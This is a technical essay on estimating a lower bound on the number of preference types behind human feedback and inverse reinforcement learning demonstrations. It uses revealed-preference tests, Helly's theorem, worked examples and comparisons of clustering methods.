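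Researchers who divide annotators into segments often choose the number of segments by a rule of thumb. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) grouped people who had labelled texts as sexist or not, and chose the number of groups using the silhouette score, which measures how much closer each person is to their own group than to the next nearest one. For English texts, the score was highest with three groups, whose members answered "yes" 22%, 44% and 64% of the time on average. For Spanish texts, it was highest with two, but the researchers argued for three because one of the two groups contained people who answered "yes" anywhere from 7% to 89% of the time. That choice may suit their purpose, but the groups mostly reflect how readily people say yes. Two annotators who rank texts identically by how sexist they are could be put in different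 groups because one has a lower threshold for calling a text sexist.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), which also clusters annotators, uses three and five groups and suggests choosing the number based on the available data and computing power. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) trains one reward model per cluster and learns which cluster each annotator belongs to. Its algorithm is meant to find the best number of clusters, but it can't find more than K because it assigns each person to one of K clusters.

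*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses low-rank reward modelling, where K is the number of shared scoring functions rather than the number of preference types. Each person's reward is a mixture of these functions, with their own weights. Even with K = 2, there can be up to 46 preference types, each with a different ranking of ten responses, because each of the 45 pairs of responses can change order once as the weight shifts from one function, such as helpfulness, to the other, such as brevity.

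Training for more types can also waste data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) studies a method that collects one answer from every type for each pair of responses and then trains the chatbot without a reward model. The method reliably finds the best chatbot for the whole population, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. If each type chose at random, two types would agree on half of the pairs and five types on one in 16.

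Unlike these methods, a lower bound on the number of types can show that a given number of reward models is too few to fit the annotators' answers. Suppose we know which annotator gave each answer, and explaining the answers takes at least three types even after allowing for some mistakes. If we then train two reward models and assign each annotator to one, the models must contradict more answers than those mistakes can explain. That is a reason to train a third model, though it might not improve the chatbot, since the types might differ only on prompts that rarely matter. A bound of one isn't a reason to stop at one model, because people with different tastes may never have judged the same responses.

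### What the data need to include

The most basic requirement is an identifier that links each annotator's comparisons. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that dataset publishers should release each annotator's answers instead of a combined label, and notes that HelpSteer2, a public dataset of rated responses, originally gave only average scores but now includes individual annotations. Those annotations help count types only if the analyst can tell which ones came from the same person.

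HelpSteer2's annotators scored responses instead of comparing them, which hides the annotators' mistakes. Comparisons derived from one person's scores are always consistent, because numbers can't form a cycle. To find out how often people contradict themselves, an analyst needs them to score the same response more than once.

Annotators also need to judge the same responses, because otherwise their answers can't conflict. Halpern and colleagues used only datasets in which several annotators judged each pair. MultiPref has four per pair and Reddit TL;DR, a set of comparisons between summaries, has 7.6 on average. But even with four annotators per pair, any two people may have judged few of the same pairs. If 200 people had split MultiPref's 9,413 pairs evenly and at random, two annotators would share fewer than three pairs on average. With a 5% error rate, two people with identical tastes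 who judge the same three pairs have a 26% chance of appearing to conflict.

A developer can ensure that annotators' comparisons overlap by giving everyone the same small set of pairs. For 200 annotators and 20 pairs, this takes only 4,000 answers, roughly a tenth of MultiPref's total.

Halpern and colleagues report that in MultiPref, an average of 63% of annotators chose the majority response. If four annotators chose by tossing coins, the average would be 69%, since they would often split three to one or all agree by luck. The lower figure suggests that ties or degrees of preference were counted as partial votes. The original answers therefore matter, because an analyst who sees only the vote shares can't tell whether annotators disagreed or had no preference.

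Cycles matter only if responses also recur, with annotators comparing at least three responses to the same prompt with one another. MultiPref has fewer than two comparisons per prompt on average, and Reddit TL;DR has about two, so nearly all the evidence of different tastes in both datasets must come from direct disagreements. If each annotator makes all three comparisons among three responses, they can reveal a complete ranking. Some mistakes also become visible, because random answers to all three form a cycle a quarter of the time.

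Letting annotators say that two responses are about equal also makes the count of preference types more accurate. When annotators have to pick one, those who are indifferent choose arbitrarily, and an analyst who treats their choices as strict preferences may find conflicts between people who don't care either way. Under GARP, an answer of "about the same" counts as indifference, which contradicts only a chain of answers that ranks one of the responses strictly above the other.

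I think developers most often skip the last requirement, repeated questions. Repeats can be used to estimate the error rate and, as Saravanan and colleagues show, to measure lasting disagreement directly. They compare how often two different people disagree on a question with how often one person changes their answer when asked twice. If the two responses are coded as +1 and −1, twice the gap between these rates is the variance, across annotators, of their average answer.

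In the earlier example where preferences split evenly and each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, two people disagree 50% of the time, and one person asked twice gives different answers 18% of the time. The gap of 32 points gives a variance of 0.64. When everyone prefers A and the error rate is the same, both figures are 18% and the gap is zero. Like the rank bound for a two-by-two table, the gap can show that there are at least two types of behaviour, but not that there are more than two.

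If a repeated comparison looks exactly like the original, an annotator who always picks the response on the left will seem perfectly consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, and saw some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. The study also included pairs of identical responses to check that annotators were paying attention. A preference study could copy this design, though I expect repeated preferences to be less stable because similarity is easier to judge than preference.

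*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also recommends checking whether answers stay the same when the question is reworded. This matters for the count of types because an annotator whose answers depend on the wording may look like two people or be assigned to the wrong type.

The number of repeats can be modest. If 100 annotators each repeat five of their 20 questions and the true error rate is 5%, about 9.5% of the 500 repeated answers will contradict the first. With sampling error, the estimated error rate could range from about 3.6% to 6.5%. The analyst should allow for the higher figure, because too small an allowance would count some mistakes as evidence of additional types.

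Analysts can also test the whole procedure before they recruit anyone. PersonalLLM, one of the datasets that Halpern and colleagues used, has 263,256 pairs of responses, each judged by ten scoring models instead of people. There are at most ten preferences, and the scores can't form cycles, so an exact count should never exceed ten. By reversing some of the answers at random, analysts could see how quickly the exact count rises above ten, and whether allowing for wrong comparisons brings it back down.

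## Applying the bounds to demonstrations

People also reveal preferences in how they do a task. Engineers record people driving, cycling or sorting goods, and infer a *reward function*, which gives each situation (or *state*) a higher number the more the person wants to be in it. The method is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for good behaviour. A robot can then pursue the inferred reward in places where nobody has demonstrated the task. As with chatbot annotators, fitting one reward to many people's recordings assumes a single preference type.

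To test that assumption, the analyst needs to know what else each person could have done. The analyst can work this out from prices and budgets for shoppers, and from the environment for demonstrators.

### The environment as a budget

IRL usually models a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A *policy* assigns an action to each state.

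*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) describes each policy by its state occupancy vector, which lists the discounted share of time the policy spends in each state. A policy's value is the sum over states of reward times occupancy. So a policy resembles a bundle of goods, with time in each state in place of the quantity of each good. The environment determines which vectors are possible, and a person who maximizes reward chooses the one with the highest value.

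A demonstrator reveals that they like their own behaviour at least as much as any other behaviour possible in their environment. If two demonstrators could each have done what the other did, their choices may contradict each other, just as two shoppers' purchases can.

### Which rewards explain a behaviour

With 100 states and five actions there are 5¹⁰⁰ policies, far too many to compare one by one. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found conditions that avoid this. Let R be the list of rewards for the states, P the matrix of probabilities of moving between states under the demonstrator's policy, and Pₐ the same matrix if the person always took action a. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

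(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every state, where I is the identity matrix.

Oh's lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives this inequality from Bellman's optimality condition. The term (I − γP)⁻¹R is the value of starting in each state and following the demonstrator's policy. A policy is optimal if no single change of action improves on it in any state. The reward for the current state does not depend on the action, so the inequality requires only that the expected value of the next state be at least as high under the demonstrator's action as under any other. With 100 states and five actions, there are 400 inequalities per person, all linear in R.

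Suppose a person can move between two rooms, X and Y, or stay put, and γ is 0.9. The person always goes to X and stays there. Staying in X forever is worth 10R(X), and starting in Y is worth R(Y) + 9R(X). The policy is optimal if 10R(X) ≥ R(Y) + 9R(X), which simplifies to R(X) ≥ R(Y).

A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies this condition and every other condition of this kind because, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, all policies are optimal for it. Any reward that is equal in all states has the same effect. An analyst who counts types with these weak inequalities will therefore always find one type, however differently people behave. Economists avoid the equivalent problem with shoppers by assuming that more is better, but the states in a decision process have no natural order that would support a similar assumption.

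An analyst can rule out the zero reward in several ways:

- Require a strict preference, so that the person's behaviour has a higher value than every alternative that isn't equivalent to it.
- Require a margin, so that its value is higher by at least some fixed amount. If rewards can be any size and there are finitely many alternatives, this is the same as strict preference, because multiplying a reward by a large number turns any positive difference into a large one. If rewards can't go above a fixed limit, the margin excludes people who only slightly prefer what they did.
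- Add a known reward for the task, such as a payment, to the unknown one. Amin and colleagues set up their problem this way. A person whose own reward is zero would then simply follow the payment, so their behaviour can contradict that hypothesis.

Ng and Russell instead used a margin to choose among the rewards that explain a behaviour, picking one that made the demonstrated actions much better than the next best actions. That helps an engineer who needs a single reward, but it doesn't help with counting types, which depends on whether two people's sets of possible rewards overlap. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli describe recent work that estimates the whole set of possible rewards, called the feasible reward set, and leaves the choice of a single reward until later.

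### Why environments need to vary

If everyone acts in the same environment, the number of types needed to explain the demonstrations depends almost entirely on how the analyst treats ties, as it does for shoppers who all face the same budget. It equals the number of different behaviours if preferences must be strict, and one if ties are allowed.

People who behave alike may also have different rewards. One person may walk to work along a street because it is the shortest route, and another because it passes a bakery. Amin and colleagues point out that infinitely many rewards fit whatever a person does in a single task. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that this is true even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

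An analyst can tell the two walkers apart by observing them in different environments, for example after the bakery moves. Amin and colleagues show how much an analyst can learn by choosing the tasks. In their design, a person starts in a random state and can either stay there forever or move to a reference state whose reward is zero. The analyst adds a known task reward to each state. The person stays only if their own reward for the state plus the task reward is at least zero, and leaves only if the total is at most zero.

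The analyst then changes the task reward and repeats the exercise. Each repetition halves the range of possible reward values for every state at once. If the person's rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to estimate each reward to within 0.01, regardless of the number of states. Two people whose rewards for some state differ by more than about 0.016 end up in different ranges, so the analyst knows they need different types.

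Estimating rewards very precisely can make the count of types less useful. If people's rewards vary continuously, few people have exactly the same ones, and after enough demonstrations nearly everyone counts as a separate type. An analyst who wants broad groups should stop at a coarser accuracy.

Usually the analyst can't choose the tasks. Amin and colleagues also consider a learner who must act in whatever tasks come up and sees a demonstration only after making a serious mistake. The learner keeps an ellipsoid that contains all the rewards still possible and acts on the one at its centre. Each demonstration rules out at least half of the ellipsoid, and the learner draws a smaller ellipsoid around the rest. The number of mistakes is at most proportional to d² log(d/ε), where d is the number of unknown rewards and ε is the loss that counts as a mistake. The learner makes few mistakes on familiar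 tasks and so learns little from them. When counting types, the analyst can likewise learn less from fifty recordings in one environment than from five in different environments.

### Rewards built from features

IRL methods often assume that reward is a weighted sum of a few *features*, such as speed or the number of collisions. Each demonstrator can then be described by the feature totals of what they did and what they could have done. The use of Helly's theorem below, the example, and the consequences for counting are derived here, not taken from the IRL papers.

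If a person chose features x when y was possible, their weights w must satisfy w·(x − y) > 0. Each inequality restricts the weights to one side of a line or plane through the origin, so the weights that explain all of a person's choices form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two vectors in the set is also in the set. A group can share a type if their convex sets have a point in common. An analyst can check this by using a linear program to search for one w with w·(x − y) ≥ 1 for every person in the group and every alternative they had.

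If a finite collection of convex sets in d dimensions has no point in common, then some d + 1 or fewer of them have no point in common (Helly's theorem). So if a group of demonstrators can't share a reward with d features, some subgroup of at most d + 1 people can't either. For shoppers, by contrast, the shortest contradictory cycle can involve any number of people.

Testing choices in pairs is not always enough, as an example with three cyclists shows. Each cyclist had two possible routes. The table lists each route's kilometres along the river and through the old town, and the weights on these distances are a and b, respectively.

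| Cyclist | Rode | Could have ridden | What this requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | 2a > b |
| 2 | (1, 3) | (2, 1) | 2b > a |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | a + b < 0 |

Any two of the cyclists can share a reward. Weights of (1, 1) explain cyclists 1 and 2, (0, −1) explains 1 and 3, and (−1, 0) explains 2 and 3. No reward explains all three, because adding the conditions for cyclists 1 and 2 gives a + b > 0, which contradicts the condition for cyclist 3. The minimum number of types is therefore two, although the conflict graph has no lines. The example also shows that the group size in Helly's theorem, d + 1, which is three here, can't be lowered in general.

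The differences between the chosen and rejected routes are (2, −1), (−1, 2) and (−1, −1), which add up to (0, 0). The three gains therefore add up to zero under any weights, so they can't all be positive. When no common weights exist, a linear programming solver can prove it by returning a weighted sum of differences that equals zero, and this sum never needs more than d + 1 differences. So if the analyst searches for the smallest partition by adding rules as contradictions turn up, each new rule concerns at most d + 1 people.

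With two features, the analyst can find the exact minimum quickly. Only the direction of the weights matters, so each possible set of weights corresponds to a point on a circle, and each person's choices are consistent with one arc of it. The minimum number of types is the smallest number of points needed for every arc to contain at least one. To find it, the analyst places a point just before the end of some arc, goes round the circle, and adds another point whenever an arc is about to end without one. The analyst repeats this starting from each arc and keeps the result with the fewest points.

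If the analyst also knows that both features are desirable, only a quarter of the circle is left. The arcs become intervals on a line, and if every two of them overlap, they all share a point. So with two desirable features, checking pairs is enough, as it was for shoppers buying two goods.

If a reward has a separate value for each state, an analyst can set one state's reward to zero, because adding a constant to all the rewards doesn't change which choices are optimal. The reward then has one fewer dimension than there are states, so with 100 states, a conflict might not show up in any group of fewer than 100 people.

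Conflicts are also rarer when there are many features. In 1962, James Wendel calculated the probability that random directions all fall on one side of some plane through the origin, which is also the probability that a single set of weights explains a set of random comparisons. With two features, this probability is 75% for three comparisons and 2% for ten. With ten features, it is 100% for ten comparisons, 50% for twenty and about 3% for thirty. In general, an analyst needs twice as many random comparisons as features for an even chance of finding a conflict.

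If each person reveals only one comparison, as the cyclists do, two types are always enough, because for almost any weights w, each comparison agrees with either w or −w. More than two types can be needed only if people chose among more than two options or made more than one choice.

The need for two types depends on the weighted-sum assumption. The six routes are all different, so without that assumption no cycle is possible and one ranking explains all three cyclists. For example, they might all prefer routes whose two distances differ more and, apart from that, shorter routes. If reward is the squared difference between the two distances minus a tenth of their total, cyclists 1 and 2 score 3.6 on the routes they rode and 0.7 on the others, and cyclist 3 scores −0.2 on the route ridden and −0.4 on the other. An analyst who finds two types with linear rewards may therefore have a single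 type and a missing feature.

### Using Afriat's theorem instead

Revealed-preference tests can avoid this assumption. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) applies Afriat's theorem to machines instead of shoppers. It requires utility to rise with every component of the response.

Krishnamurthy's main application is to radars that adapt to what they track. Suppose a radar divides its time between several drones. The drones' owner controls how they manoeuvre, which affects how precisely the radar can predict each drone's position. Krishnamurthy treats that precision as the drone's price and the share of the radar's time it gets as the quantity bought. The radar has to keep the total cost within a limit. If its responses to many manoeuvres satisfy GARP, the owner can use them to narrow down what the radar will do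 next.

A demonstrator's limits rarely look like a shopper's budget, so a 2009 version of Afriat's theorem by Françoise Forges and Enrico Minelli is more useful here. It replaces the cost of a bundle with any continuous, increasing function g, where a response x is possible if g(x) ≤ 0. A person limited by both time and battery power has two such functions, and g is the larger of the two. If gᵢ(xⱼ) is negative, person i could have done what person j did and still had something to spare. The test checks for cycles of such comparisons, as before.

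An analyst can apply this test to demonstrations pooled from several people, and all the earlier methods for finding consistent groups then apply too. But the analyst must know each person's g, everyone must use up their limit, and every component of the response must be something people want more of. The number of deliveries meets this last condition, but distance along a river may not.

Krishnamurthy also covers several agents at once, but he tests whether radars with their own utility functions coordinate, in the sense of maximizing a weighted sum of those utilities. He does not test how few utility functions would explain the radars' behavior.

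### Noisy measurements

If the analyst measures responses imprecisely, the recorded data can violate GARP even when the real behaviour doesn't. Krishnamurthy deals with this by loosening Afriat's inequalities to

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) + T),

where the x are the recorded responses, and finding the smallest T of zero or more for which they have a solution. For any fixed T the inequalities are linear, so the computer only needs to search over one number.

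The analyst then compares this T with M, the largest amount by which measurement errors raise the apparent cost of one response relative to another. If one utility function explains the real responses and M is not negative, T can't be larger than M. The analyst doesn't observe M, but can simulate it if the distribution of the errors is known. To limit the chance of a false rejection to 5%, the analyst rejects the single utility function only when T is above the 95th percentile of the simulated M.

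Krishnamurthy states that T ≤ M also implies that the real responses maximize a utility function. This isn't true in general, because errors can hide a contradiction. The two households in the earlier example bought (2, 4) and (4, 2) and contradicted each other. If the analyst records the first purchase as (5, 4) by mistake, the second household could not have afforded the recorded purchase, so the contradiction disappears. T is then 0 and M is 3. The limit on false rejections doesn't depend on this claim.

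The test extends to several types without any correction for testing many groups. Let c be the 95th percentile of M for the whole sample. If the people in a group share a utility function, the smallest T at which the group passes is no larger than M for that group, which is no larger than M for the whole sample. So with 95% probability, the groups defined by people's true utility functions all pass with T = c. The smallest number of groups into which the sample can be divided so that every group passes with T = c is therefore a lower bound on the number of utility functions, with 95% confidence. The bound allows for measurement errors, but allows for errors of choice only if they have the same form.

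Krishnamurthy also searches for probes (in his example, drone manoeuvres) that make the test less likely to miss behaviour that doesn't maximize anything. His algorithm makes a small random change to all the probes, estimates the error rate with that change and with its opposite, and moves the probes in the direction with the lower rate. An analyst could choose environments for demonstrators in a similar way, so that people with different rewards are more likely to make choices that contradict each other.

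The person or machine being observed can also mislead the analyst. Krishnamurthy describes how a radar could change its responses slightly so that its true utility function only just satisfies Afriat's inequalities, which makes that function harder to identify. An analyst counting types therefore has to trust demonstrators not to disguise their preferences.

### How IRL methods choose the number of rewards

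Researchers who fit several rewards to demonstrations usually estimate probabilities rather than look for contradictions between choices. In *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) assume that people take better actions more often, but not always. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, K, and the algorithm starts with K random rewards. It then alternates between estimating the probability that each demonstration came from each reward and refitting each reward with the demonstrations weighted by those probabilities.

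The researchers tested the method on 12 paths through a 25-square grid with puddles, five from a simulated expert who avoided the puddles and seven from one who ignored them. With K set to 5, the method produced two distinct policies and three copies, so K worked as an upper limit, and the researchers found the number of types by spotting the duplicates. Duplicates are easy to spot in a grid this small, but with real people the copies would differ a little, and the analyst would have to decide how similar two rewards must be to count as one.

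Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, estimate the number of reward functions along with the functions themselves. They use a Dirichlet process, a prior under which each recording joins an existing cluster with probability proportional to the cluster's size, or starts a new one with probability proportional to a constant α. They compared the two approaches on simulated driving by three agents with different rewards. The last column shows the average value an agent would lose by acting on the inferred reward instead of its own.

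| Method | Clusters found, on average | Loss in value |
|---|---|---|
| A separate reward for each recording | Not applicable | 0.52 |
| Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' method, K = 3 | 2.2 | 4.53 |
| Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' method, K = 6 | 3.1 | 0.89 |
| Dirichlet process, uniform prior on rewards | 3.3 | 0.35 |
| Dirichlet process, normal prior on rewards | 3.1 | 0.36 |

Setting K to the true number gave too few clusters and did much worse than not grouping the recordings. In another test, the older method's results varied widely, which Choi and Kim attribute to its tendency to settle on a solution that is only locally best. The method may have settled on such a solution here too.

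However, the Dirichlet process places a prior on the number of types. With α set to 1, the prior expected number of clusters is about four for 30 recordings and about six for 300. The data can outweigh this prior, but an estimate of three or four types from a small sample may depend heavily on it.

More recent methods use neural networks, and many of them need K in advance. In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) tested one such method, Ess-InfoGAIL, on simulated robots with K set to 3, 6 and 12. Its clusters agreed best with the robots' real modes of behaviour when K was correct. For a hopping robot with three modes, the agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 1.00, 0.58 and 0.42. For a robot arm that pushes objects, with six modes, it was 0.74, 0.90 and 0.62.

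Their own method groups recordings before fitting rewards. A neural network maps each recording to a point so that similar movements are close together. The method then links nearby points, finds clusters in the resulting graph, and fits a reward to each cluster, without needing K. Its clusters matched the real modes perfectly for three of the five robots, and it beat or tied Ess-InfoGAIL on all five.

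On another arm, which has to touch a target with its fingertip, the method found 12 clusters from six built-in modes because it split each mode into elbow-up and elbow-down clusters. The reward for the task depends only on the fingertip, so 12 is double the number of rewards. Mone and colleagues still see the split as an advantage, because it shows what the data contain and lets a user choose an elbow position.

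A strict revealed-preference test could mistake a difference in movement for a difference in preference. If two demonstrators reach the same target from the same starting position, one with the elbow up and the other with it down, the test treats each as preferring their own way. The analyst can avoid this by describing behaviour only with features that could matter for the reward. If those features cover only the fingertip, two movements with the same fingertip path count as the same behaviour.

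The older methods remain in use for small problems. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes a study that sorted students into subtypes based on records of their learning, using a version of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' approach with 17 discrete features. According to the paper, this approach can't handle large, continuous sets of states. Mone and colleagues similarly write that methods that infer K with a Dirichlet process or something similar are often too slow for continuous movement.

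Like the methods for choosing the number of reward models, none of these methods shows that a smaller number would fail. An analyst could use contradictions to find the smallest K worth trying, then fit the rewards with one of these methods.

### When the count is too high

The count is a lower bound only if each person really made every comparison attributed to them. If the analyst wrongly assumes that someone could have done something, the false comparison may create a conflict between people who want the same thing. Omitting an option the person did have only reduces the test's power. So it's safer to use a short list of alternatives that each person certainly had than everything the environment allows.

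Lack of skill is the most common reason for false alternatives. Two drivers may both want to park as quickly as possible, but one can't parallel park and drives on to a car park. An analyst who assumes that anyone can parallel park will conclude that this driver prefers car parks. It helps to compare what each person did only with things that person has managed to do on other occasions.

The analyst can also allow for small losses, but only if the scale of rewards is fixed, because otherwise the zero reward fits again. In the cycling example, suppose every kilometre lowers the reward by the same amount, whichever way the route goes. Cyclist 3 took the shorter route, and cyclists 1 and 2 rode 4 kilometres when they could have ridden 3. If the analyst allows for a detour of one kilometre, a single type explains all three.

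Probabilistic methods allow for mistakes automatically, but they can confuse skill with preference in another way. In Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' model, doubling all of a person's rewards has the same effect as making the person more reliable. Because the model uses the same reliability for everyone, it fits a careful person with larger rewards than a careless person who has the same preferences, and may put them in separate clusters.

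Beliefs cause similar problems. A cyclist who thinks a bridge is closed takes a longer route, and the analyst, who knows it is open, infers a dislike of bridges. The analyst can't solve this by allowing people to hold any belief, because even one reward explains all behaviour if people may have expected every alternative to end in disaster. Letting people practise in the environment first, or asking them what they expect, narrows the range of beliefs the analyst has to allow for.

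People's goals also change. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues give the example of a driver who wants to get to the shop safely one day and is rushing to a meeting on another. Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2017), in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, suggest that no single reward may explain even one person's behaviour, because people can be inherently inconsistent. An analyst who treats each recording as a separate person gets a bound on the number of goals instead of the number of people's preferences. This works if each goal lasts for a whole recording, as Choi and Kim assume.

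Goals can also change within a recording. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) considers a person sorting onions who may switch between two techniques, one of which is quicker but less accurate. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (2015) lets the reward change partway through a recording.

For a lower bound, the analyst can cut each recording into short segments and assume only that the goal stays the same within each one. The person's later goals still affect the state they reach at the end of a segment. But if actions have predictable results, a segment must be at least as good as any other way of getting from the same starting state to the same final state in the same time, whatever comes afterwards. Using only these alternatives keeps the comparisons valid but reduces their number.

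Hidden constraints have the same effect as a lack of skill. A courier may avoid a street because the employer forbids it, and a walker may avoid one because it has steps. Krishnamurthy's version of the theorem with general limits requires the analyst to know each person's limits exactly. The analyst can detect some hidden constraints by comparing one person's choices across several environments. For example, a courier who never uses a certain street, however much time it would save, may not be allowed to. But a strong dislike of the street would lead to the same choices, and the analyst could tell the two apart only by asking the courier.
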